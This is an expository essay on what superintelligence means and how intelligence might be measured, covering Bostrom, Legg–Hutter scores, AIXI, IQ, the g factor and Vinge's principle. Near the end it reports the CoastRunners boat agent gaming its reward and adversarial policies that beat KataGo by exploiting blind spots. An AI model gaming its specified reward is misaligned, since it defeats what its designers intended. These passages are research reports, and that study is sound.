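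Both projects suited a large team of fast workers. The proofs split into pieces, agents could check each piece in Lean, and nobody had to wait for a laboratory. The projects are much weaker evidence of quality, because people had already found the main arguments, and enough mathematicians with enough years could presumably have written the same Lean. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard stresses the Fermat formalisation is not new mathematics. Anthropic agrees that the novelty lies in the checking.

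Axiom's project did involve some new mathematics. The agents' work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was that a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem relied on a false claim, and repairing the proof required a new theorem. But Huxiu reports that two human specialists, Lyons and Solomon, collaborated on the repair and that it built on Solomon's work from 1976. This makes it hard to tell how much of the insight came from the AI.

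A discovery by AI alone wouldn't settle whether its thinking is better in quality than ours either. In September, about 10,000 cooperating OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, in under four days, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. The result was new mathematics, but 10,000 agents working for four days put in about 110 years of round-the-clock work, or more if each thinks faster than a person. Human specialists might have found the proof with the same amount of thinking. To show a difference in quality, one would have to give them that much time and see them fail.

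### Are companies already superintelligent?

In a talk in November 2025, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that superintelligence has been around for thousands of years. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports his examples: corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which all have capabilities that individuals lack. He also described Kaizen, a system that Japan introduced after the Second World War. No line worker can learn everything about making a car, so factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider process, which made them better at improving their own steps.

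Weyl is right that organisations can do things that no individual can. Nobody could design and build an airliner alone. But companies fail Bostrom's requirement of breadth, because they far outperform individuals mainly where they can divide up the work. If an aircraft manufacturer needs a poem, it can ask its best poet, and the result will be no better than what that employee would have written at home. (If a committee revises it, it will probably be worse.)

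Companies are also slow. When somebody steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can react as quickly as anyone else would. *Superintelligence 5* notes that the company adds no new thinking at that moment, because it did its thinking months or years earlier, when it set procedures and incentives for staff. A civilisation has more breadth than a company, since it can find a top performer in every field. But having the best poet or conversationalist as a member doesn't make it much better than that person at poetry or conversation.

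Weyl's claim is more plausible under the looser standard that Smith applies to AI. A large company has broad competence because its staff do, and it does mental work that no individual could. If today's AI is superintelligent on those grounds, a company such as Toyota probably is too.

Weyl cares more about how engineers build AI than about what gets called superintelligent. He thinks systems designed apart from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and not very useful because they don't fit into how people produce things. One can agree with him and still use Bostrom's definition.

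### Thinking better

A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice. It needn't be faster or better at tasks people can already do. An outside observer could recognize one because people couldn't match its results even with far more time and many more colleagues.

This is hard to recognise in a real case. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof runs to 1,147 pages in ordinary mathematical language, and the five physicists who assessed the result wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, Mint reports. The proof may contain ideas that are unusually hard for people to grasp, or it may just be too long to fully understand in the roughly two weeks they had.

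Bostrom compares humans with other animals to argue that quality superintelligence is possible. Human brains have much the same basic design as those of other apes, yet humans have language, science and long-term planning. No number of chimpanzees, however fast they thought, would write a physics textbook. If fairly small changes in brain design gave humans such abilities, further changes might produce a mind with abilities that no human has.

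He makes a similar comparison between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. Some people, for example, can't recognise a familiar tune although they hear and reason normally, and more time to think doesn't help. There may be other talents that all humans lack without noticing.

The argument assumes that brain design explains most of the difference. A child who grew up alone in a forest wouldn't write a physics textbook either, so accumulated culture must explain some of it, and the evidence on chimpanzees bears on how much. The argument also assumes that there are more abilities to gain. Human thought may already be able to reach any idea, given enough time and memory, in which case better thinking would just be faster thinking. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether human thought has this reach.

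Even if both assumptions hold, finding the right changes could be difficult. Evolution took millions of years to make the changes that led to human intelligence, and a change that looks small can be one of very few that work. So the comparison with animals is a good reason to take quality superintelligence seriously, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to build.

Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. He distinguishes a system's *direct reach*, the tasks it can do itself, from its *indirect reach*, which includes tasks it could do by first building a more suitable system. A very fast mind might work on a task for what feels to it like centuries and fail, then design a better mind that succeeds. This works only if it can design the better mind without too many slow experiments.

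### What more computing power adds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones that grow with computing power:

- **Input and output speed.** Current language models can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Internal processing speed.** More computing power lets a system do each step of its thinking sooner or pursue more lines of thought at once.
- **Working memory and memorisation.** An AI can keep far more in mind than a person can, and current systems have memorised large parts of the internet.
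- **Substrate independence.** An AI can move to a faster or more energy-efficient computer, perhaps even while running.
- **Lossless replication.** People can copy an AI along with everything it remembers, pause it, and restore it from a backup.
- **High-bandwidth sharing of experience.** AIs can store, replay and learn from one another's experiences.

Most of these make systems faster or more numerous. Working memory probably improves quality the most, since a mind that could hold all 15,000 pages of the classification at once might notice connections that a specialist in one part would miss.

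Bostrom's list includes another advantage that bears on quality, which is that software is easy to edit. Developers can change a program's design, test it and restore the original if the change makes things worse, while nobody can do that with a brain. He also notes that electronic components are about ten million times faster than neurons. A digital mind wouldn't necessarily think that much faster, though, because it may need many more steps for each thought.

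Genewein and colleagues also mention some disadvantages of digital machines. Brains use analogue computation, which could in principle need less energy. Genewein and colleagues also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that people benefit from communicating slowly. Because people can process far more information than they can say or hear, they have to form deep models of the world and of other people, and pack what they know into abstractions. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to do this. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems many human abstractions anyway, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

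## Measuring intelligence on a single scale

Good's ultraintelligent machine would "far surpass" people, and Chalmers's AI++ would be at least as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse. Checking whether a machine met either description would require a single scale that covers mice, people and machines. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter made an ambitious attempt to build one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

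### The Legg–Hutter score

They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they replaced each part of that sentence with mathematics. The result is the Legg–Hutter score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and chooses its next action.
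- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. The rewards express the goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular computer, the *reference machine*.
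- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ is an instruction to multiply each result by its weight and add up the products for every environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ (upsilon) is the sum, which is the agent's score.

An environment can be very simple. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, somebody repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins, and the agent guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count and adjusts its guess will earn more, so learning raises its score. Chess is also an environment, but its description is longer.

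There are infinitely many computable environments, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, not 58, even though the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of the rest of the definition but rejects this weighting.

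Narrow systems score low on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would collect a lot of reward at chess and very little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, since that program learns something in almost every environment. They weren't sure where a human would rank, because much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses, which are no help in most computable environments.

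### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest possible score. He called it AIXI, from "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi). It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, with the same weights as in the score. After each observation, it uses Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, to shift weight towards the environments that predicted what it saw. It then calculates the expected reward of every action it could take, considering everything that might follow, and picks the best. It doesn't need a separate instruction to explore, because an unfamiliar action that is likely to yield useful information already has a high expected reward.

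Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is best only on the weighted average across environments, so other agents can beat it in particular ones. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of Google's self-driving car, which would drive better on real roads than a car controlled by AIXI because it starts with a lot of information about roads. This comparison is a little unfair because AIXI is a method of learning. Genewein and colleagues say that one should compare AIXI with a trained system only after giving AIXI the same training data.

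Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact Legg–Hutter score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Proving that a description is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those programs will eventually stop. Researchers can therefore keep finding shorter descriptions without knowing whether the latest one is the shortest. Even if AIXI were given the weights that depend on K, checking every possible future would take far too long.

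Researchers can still approximate both the universal intelligence measure and AIXI. Legg and Hutter suggested generating a large sample of environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) developed this idea into a practical test. Some programs also get closer to AIXI as they get more computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, though, the simplest of these programs need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for each equal increase in intelligence.

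### How the weights decide the winner

Even an exact calculation wouldn't settle every argument about who is more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and two agents, P and Q. P is excellent in A and poor in B, and Q is the opposite.

| | Result in A | Result in B | Score if A weighs 0.5 and B 0.25 | Score if A weighs 0.25 and B 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
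| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.375 | 0.525 |

With the first set of weights, P scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, and Q scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375. If the weights are swapped, Q scores higher, by 0.525 to 0.325, even though neither agent has changed. P scores higher whenever A's weight is more than about 1.17 times B's.

The weights can change because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The chess environment takes one short line on a machine with a built-in command for chess, but pages on another machine. This effect is limited, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the reference machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. But because K is in the exponent, even a 20-bit translator, which would be absurdly short, could change a weight by a factor of about a million. A shift of one bit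 in each environment is enough to make P and Q change places.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can matter. They designed reference machines that give an enormous weight to one environment, in which the agent must follow an arbitrary routine and never gets any reward again if it departs from it. An AIXI that starts with those weights will follow the routine as long as the routine brings in some reward, because it expects to lose all future reward if it departs. It therefore never finds out that the threat is empty. Its score on an ordinary reference machine can be arbitrarily close to the bottom of the scale. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, scores close to the top of the scale on some reference machine.

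Adding exploration can make AIXI less easily misled. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favouring the more likely ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. This helps the agent but doesn't make the score less arbitrary, since someone still has to choose the weights.

Defenders of the score reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter call their own machines unnatural. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a different machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. But no one has found a satisfactory test of naturalness. One could require that the machine have a short translator to some standard computer, but then somebody has to choose the standard. *Hierarchical Solomonoff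 Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer by ruling out classes of machines that allow arbitrary weights.

The reply works well when one agent is far better than another nearly everywhere. It doesn't help with P and Q, because two natural machines could easily differ by one bit. Genewein and colleagues don't need the reply to cover this case, because they use the score to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum with AIXI at the end, and they say explicitly that they don't mean it literally.

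### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

If there are only finitely many environments, each can have the same weight, but then no agent is better than any other.

Suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible strings, a program that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and one that always switches is right for the other four. If all eight strings are equally likely, both programs are right half the time, and so is every other program, however clever. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known result of this kind, the no-free-lunch theorem. They showed that all search methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight.

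According to the theorem, no method can be better than the rest without an assumption about which problems are likely to come up. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem doesn't apply to their score, because they don't weight environments equally. Possible futures aren't equally likely in the real world either. If they were, the ground would be as likely to dissolve under your next step as to hold you up, and a human brain would be no use. Since brains are useful, the theorem can't rule out a machine that is better than people at every problem people face.

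Any claim of general ability depends on the mix of problems used to judge it. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) builds a formal theory on this point, in which "general" has no meaning until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each comes up and what resources the system may use. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system from counting as an AGI, for instance when tasks it fails differ only in wording from tasks it passes. If "small" instead means that only a few of the tasks change, a system is fairly safe from losing its status only if it passes comfortably.

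### Skill and learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that performance scores alone are a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account how much it knew beforehand, how much practice it had, and how different the new tasks are from what it had practised.

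Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after two million. They would score equally on a test afterwards, but Chollet would call the first much more intelligent. LeCun's point that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours is likewise partly a complaint about how much training self-driving cars need.

Fast learners also get higher Legg–Hutter scores, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. But the score doesn't penalise an agent for what it knew at the start. Legg and Hutter say they wouldn't care if an agent did well only because it had a gigantic table of prepared answers. Such an agent would score badly on Chollet's measure, because its designer supplied the answers.

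How a machine got its skills hardly matters for predicting what it could do to the world next week. Its efficiency at learning them is a better guide to how it will cope with something nobody has seen before. Chollet still faces the problem of weights, because he has to choose a range of tasks and decide how much each counts. His formal version also measures complexity by the length of programs.

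### Why an IQ in the thousands means nothing

The most familiar scale is IQ, which writers sometimes extend to machines. Tim Urban, for example, mentions an IQ of 12,952 in an essay. IQ doesn't measure intelligence in the way that metres measure height, although a figure like 12,952 makes it look as if it does.

To set up an IQ test, psychologists give it to a large sample of people and rank the results. They then convert the ranks into scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. Someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the average and did better than about 98% of people. This doesn't mean the person is 30% more intelligent than average or has 30 more units of anything.

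A score of 12,952 would be 12,852 points above the average, or about 857 standard deviations. On the bell curve, the proportion of people who score that high is one in a number with about 159,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits. The highest-ranked of the roughly eight billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195. Scores above that have no meaning on this scale because there is nobody left to outrank.

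Psychologists used to calculate IQ by dividing a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplying by 100. On that definition, a ten-year-old with an IQ of 12,952 would perform like a typical person aged 1,295. No one lives that long, so the older definition doesn't give the score a meaning either.

Lower scores also mislead when the test-taker is a machine. An IQ test is informative because people who are good at its puzzles tend to be good at many other things. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that this is a fact about humans. Language models have scored above the human average on such tests without having the other abilities that a person with that score would probably have. Long before language models, Legg and Hutter noted that a computer might get a respectable IQ score with a few special-purpose algorithms and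 be almost useless at anything else.

### The evidence for a general factor

A single scale would be much easier to defend if abilities rose and fell together, and among people they do to some extent. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this.

Researchers can measure how strong this pattern is by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. It would account for 100% of the variation if all the tests agreed perfectly, and about 10% if there were ten unrelated tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it typically accounts for 40–60% in human tests. Different sets of tests also give nearly the same *g*, with correlations above 0.95, and *g* predicts education, job performance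 and health.

Psychologists disagree about what causes these correlations. One underlying capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, may produce them. But they would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities, some of them shared with other tests, or if abilities helped one another to grow during childhood. On these last two accounts, *g* is a useful summary, like a share index, but doesn't cause anything.

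Several groups have done the same analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a general factor in the results of 156 models on 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Krakauer found one that accounted for 90% of the variation in a smaller set of models.

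| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer, all models with complete data | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

These percentages are higher than the human ones, but the difference may not mean much. With only four benchmarks, a single factor accounts for at least 25% of the variation even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. The models also come from different years, and later ones are better at nearly everything. If you tested children aged four to sixteen on reading, arithmetic, sprinting and grip strength, a single factor, age, would account for most of the variation. Krakauer himself warns about this, and adds that models learn from overlapping data and that companies train them with the benchmarks in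 mind.

Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened since companies began to release models that specialise in step-by-step reasoning. His figures fall from 92% to 64%, but the last one is based on four models, which he says is too few to confirm anything. An earlier analysis of 29 models found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) that were only moderately correlated.

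A strong common factor among AI models would rank the models against each other, but it wouldn't put people and machines on one scale. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 and eleven people a game in which they had to search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes they had already ruled out. The people mainly struggled to remember where they had looked, and they were almost perfect when they could see a list of their moves. The models always had the list, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures because they couldn't make good use of it. A score that combines memory and reasoning from pictures will therefore favour people or models depending on how much each skill counts.

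### The case against any single scale

In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he complains that people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses at the high end and AI about to pass them all. He thinks that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, which different minds have in different proportions, and that species can't be ranked on one scale for a machine to move up. A calculator and a search engine each exceed us in one respect. He predicts that future machines will exceed us in many more, but that no single machine will do everything better than we do. He notes that machines as a group have outdone human muscles for two centuries, yet no one machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

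Kelly supports this prediction with an engineer's rule that one can't optimise everything at once. He expects a mind that does everything to lose to specialists in each field, as a Swiss army knife loses to a proper set of tools. The rule is loosely related to the no-free-lunch theorem, and the blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to it at length. The post accepts that there are trade-offs but denies that they must keep a machine near the human level on the tasks that matter. A brain has to run on little energy, fit through a birth canal and keep its owner socially accepted, and an AI can give up all of that to think better. And if mental abilities mostly came at each other's expense, people who were good at one thing would tend to be bad at others, whereas Spearman found the opposite.

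A generalist can also use specialists. A language model may play worse chess than a chess engine, but if it can run the engine, it can play just as well. This makes Kelly's Swiss army knife a poor comparison for any system that can use other software.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully that no one can reduce general intelligence to a single number without making arbitrary choices. They define it almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. Someone could list every type of task, give each a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but someone else could build an equally plausible model that gives a very different number.

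They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not seen in people. Even within one domain, it can be brilliant and then make a mistake that hardly any human would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake shows that a system lacks general intelligence. Optical illusions often fool us, and a visitor immune to them might find our errors just as ridiculous. They object to Legg's test for AGI, which a machine fails if testers can find one ordinary task it can't do, because it treats what people happen to find easy as the standard for everyone.

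The weights are arbitrary, but this matters more for some comparisons than for others. The points table for the decathlon is arbitrary too. A different table might change who wins the silver medal, but no sensible table would put an average office worker ahead of the Olympic champion. Similarly, people don't need to agree on weights to say that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-4. Arbitrary weights do rule out treating small differences in a total as facts about intelligence, or saying that a machine is exactly twice as intelligent as a person. They are also a problem for any graph that shows intelligence growing exponentially, since such a graph needs units on its vertical axis.

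Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to stay better than machines at some things for as long as the two have different designs. Different designs are a good reason to expect machines' abilities to be uneven compared with ours, but machines could still be better than people at everything. For example, a machine might be a million times better than people at arithmetic and only slightly better at choosing a birthday present.

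### Dominance

A machine like that would be superintelligent on any scale, so we don't need a scale to call it superintelligent. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every domain and better in some. Suppose a third agent, R, scores 0.95 in both A and B. It beats P and Q with any positive weights, because it scores higher than they do in each environment. If R did worse than P in even one environment, giving nearly all the weight to that environment would put P ahead.

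The best reply to Kelly is that "smarter than humans" can mean "at least as good as the best human at everything, and better at most things". This relation, dominance, is meaningful even if intelligence has a thousand dimensions. It also avoids Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main complaint, about arbitrary weights, because it doesn't use any. Dominance doesn't measure how large the difference is, so it can't express the "far" in Good's definition as a single number. But one can require a wide margin in each domain separately, using whatever units suit that domain.

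The reply fails when each side of a comparison is better at some tasks. Osprey, the imaginary system that beats everyone on 950 of 1,000 tasks, does worse than most adults on ten simple ones. It therefore doesn't dominate an ordinary adult, let alone the best expert in each field, and nobody dominates Osprey. Dominance ranks neither Osprey nor the adult above the other, and that would still be true if Osprey did worse on only one task. It also can't rank two AI systems when each is better at something, which is usually the case with competing models.

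Beating the best human at every task is a demanding standard when there are many tasks. Suppose that a system has a 99% chance of beating the best human at each of 1,000 tasks, and that the results are independent. Its chance of winning at all of them is about one in 23,000. The real chance would be higher because abilities tend to improve together, and a stronger general factor would raise it further. But a longer list is still more likely to include a task at which the system loses.

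Leike and Hutter proved that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. Any two different agents would act differently in some situation. One environment leads to that situation and then gives full reward forever to any agent that does what the first agent does, and nothing to the rest. A second environment does the reverse. It would be natural to leave out such silly environments, but then somebody has to decide what belongs on the list.

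Bostrom's "virtually all" sensibly avoids the problem by allowing exceptions, but one must then weight abilities again to decide how many exceptions are too many and which ones matter. Poor judgement about badly stacked shelves probably matters less than being unable to remember last week's instructions, though it might matter more in a warehouse.

It often helps to require dominance only on the tasks relevant to a particular question. To find out whether Osprey could start Good's intelligence explosion, we can compare it with the best AI researchers on every task involved in designing a better AI. If it is ahead on all of them, its inability to judge shelves doesn't matter. But if the work takes months and depends on remembering instructions, its bad memory could be enough to stop it, no matter how many of the other tasks it does better.

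## Predicting an agent that is more capable than you

Suppose Osprey's developers fix its memory, and it becomes better than the best AI researchers at every part of their work. Nobody could then predict which design for a better AI it would try first, because anyone able to predict that would already have the design. The developers might still be fairly confident that the design would work.

### The character who is cleverer than the author

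Novelists ran into this problem before engineers did. In 1966 Vinge published "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee that becomes as clever as a person through a link to a computer. He never wrote the natural sequel, about the first human to get the same treatment. When he once tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account appears in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

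Writers mostly avoid the problem by describing what a superhuman mind achieves but not how it reasons. In Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991), an experimental drug makes the narrator vastly more intelligent, and he invents a new language to think in. Chiang only has to report that the language works. In Stanisław Lem's "Golem XIV" (1981), a supercomputer lectures at length, but it simplifies its ideas for a human audience, so Lem doesn't have to write anything beyond his own intelligence.

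An author can also spend a month on a reply that the character gives at once. This can make a speed superintelligence convincing, but it doesn't help with ideas that the author would never have had. Vinge explained in an interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, that he eventually invented "zones of thought" to get around this limit on science fiction. The zones include regions of his fictional galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible.

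Vinge thought forecasters faced the same obstacle. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that the creation of superhuman intelligence would be a point where "our models must be discarded". He said writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully already felt "an opaque wall across the future" getting closer. In the Lightspeed interview, he compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence with earlier technological change. He said that if you brought Mark Twain to the present, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but you could never explain it to a goldfish.

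Vinge later stated the claim more cautiously. In an email debate between Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he said that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. This version is easier to defend, because people can often predict things they don't understand. Hal Finney pointed out in the same debate that even a butterfly correctly treats a person as something to avoid.

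### Vinge's principle

The part of Vinge's claim that has held up best is now called Vinge's principle: in a complex domain, you cannot predict exactly what an agent more capable than you will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues for it using Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose you could predict which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
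2. Whenever it was your turn, you could work out what Deep Blue would do in your place and play that.
3. You would then play as well as Deep Blue.
4. You don't play as well as Deep Blue, so you can't predict all of its moves.

The argument shows only that a weaker player will guess a stronger player's moves wrong often enough, or at important enough moments, to account for the difference in strength. A beginner can still predict that Deep Blue will recapture when its queen is taken, or that it will play its only legal move. The argument also works only because anyone who knows a chess move can play it. In tennis, knowing where a champion will serve doesn't enable you to serve there.

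The principle doesn't apply in very simple domains. Two people who have mastered noughts and crosses can't surprise each other in any way that matters, and a superintelligence couldn't surprise them either.

A reader of the Arbital page correctly objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program with pen and paper and get every move right. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who examined one a minute, without sleeping, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. Vinge's principle applies only to what people can predict by their own thinking in the time available. Anyone with a second copy of the program and the same hardware can predict its moves very well, but only by having the machine compute them.

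### Sure of the result, unsure of the move

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and had good reason to expect it to beat most opponents. Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for being unsure of an agent's next actions while being confident of their outcome. As an agent gets more capable, observers become less sure of its actions and more sure of the outcome.

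Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on this. In the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

where d is the player's lead in rating points. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With no lead, E is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each extra 400 points makes the ratio between the two players' expected scores ten times larger.

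If you could guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, which would be quite good, your chance of guessing all 40 moves in a game would be about one in a trillion. But if that player is rated 800 points above the opponent, you can expect your prediction of the result to be wrong very rarely. Longer contests make the result even more certain. With a 400-point rating gap, no draws and independent games, the weaker player would win about one 11-game match in 5,700.

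Being hard to predict doesn't make a chess player good. Someone who picks legal moves at random is about as unpredictable as a player can be and loses to nearly everyone. Arbital describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue. For each position, you estimate the probability of each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions for the next move are therefore the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

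You should also react differently to a surprising move from each program. Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above all the others, including the one you thought was best. If it plays something you considered very unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays the same move, it probably picked a bad move at random, and your chances have improved.

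### What the prediction depends on

You can infer the result from an agent's ability only if you know what the agent is trying to achieve, the domain rewards skill, and the agent's advantage holds in its actual situation. People who say that a superintelligence would "simply win" are usually assuming all three.

A chess hustler may lose the first game on purpose to raise the stakes for the second. Someone who knows the hustler's strength but not the plan will bet on the wrong player. With AI systems, the more common mistake is to confuse the goal the designers intended with the one they specified. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It kept catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored about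 20% more than human players did on average. Anyone who expected a better agent to finish the race sooner would have been wrong because the agent was so good at scoring. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) discusses many solutions of this kind, which earn the specified reward but defeat its purpose.

In a well-known reply to Vinge, quoted in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Bostrom suggested that the world after superintelligence might be fairly predictable. The makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values. Forecasters would then mainly need to work out which values the makers were likely to have. This is a good use of Vingean uncertainty, but it assumes that makers can give a system the values they intend, which OpenAI failed to do with its boat-racing agent.

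Observers can sometimes predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables. They could guess that something intelligent had designed the cables to carry power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for. Most goals need energy and materials, so one can expect a capable agent to want these even when its final aim is unknown.

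The second condition fails wherever extra skill stops improving the result. We should not expect a superintelligence to beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, or to predict a fair roulette wheel from past spins. Real tasks vary in how much extra skill helps, and a forecast about a superintelligence must account for this.

### How amateur-level play beats superhuman Go programs

The third condition is the easiest to overlook, and the best evidence about it comes from Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. Programs have been stronger than the best humans since the late 2010s. KataGo was the strongest publicly available program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

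Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When choosing its moves, the adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It couldn't see the network's weights, and in a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

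The first adversary won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

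They trained another adversary against this protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a powerful home computer.

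The adversary is bad at Go and loses to human amateurs, whereas KataGo beats professionals. Applying the Elo formula to the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which is absurd for a player that loses to amateurs. Elo gives each player a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

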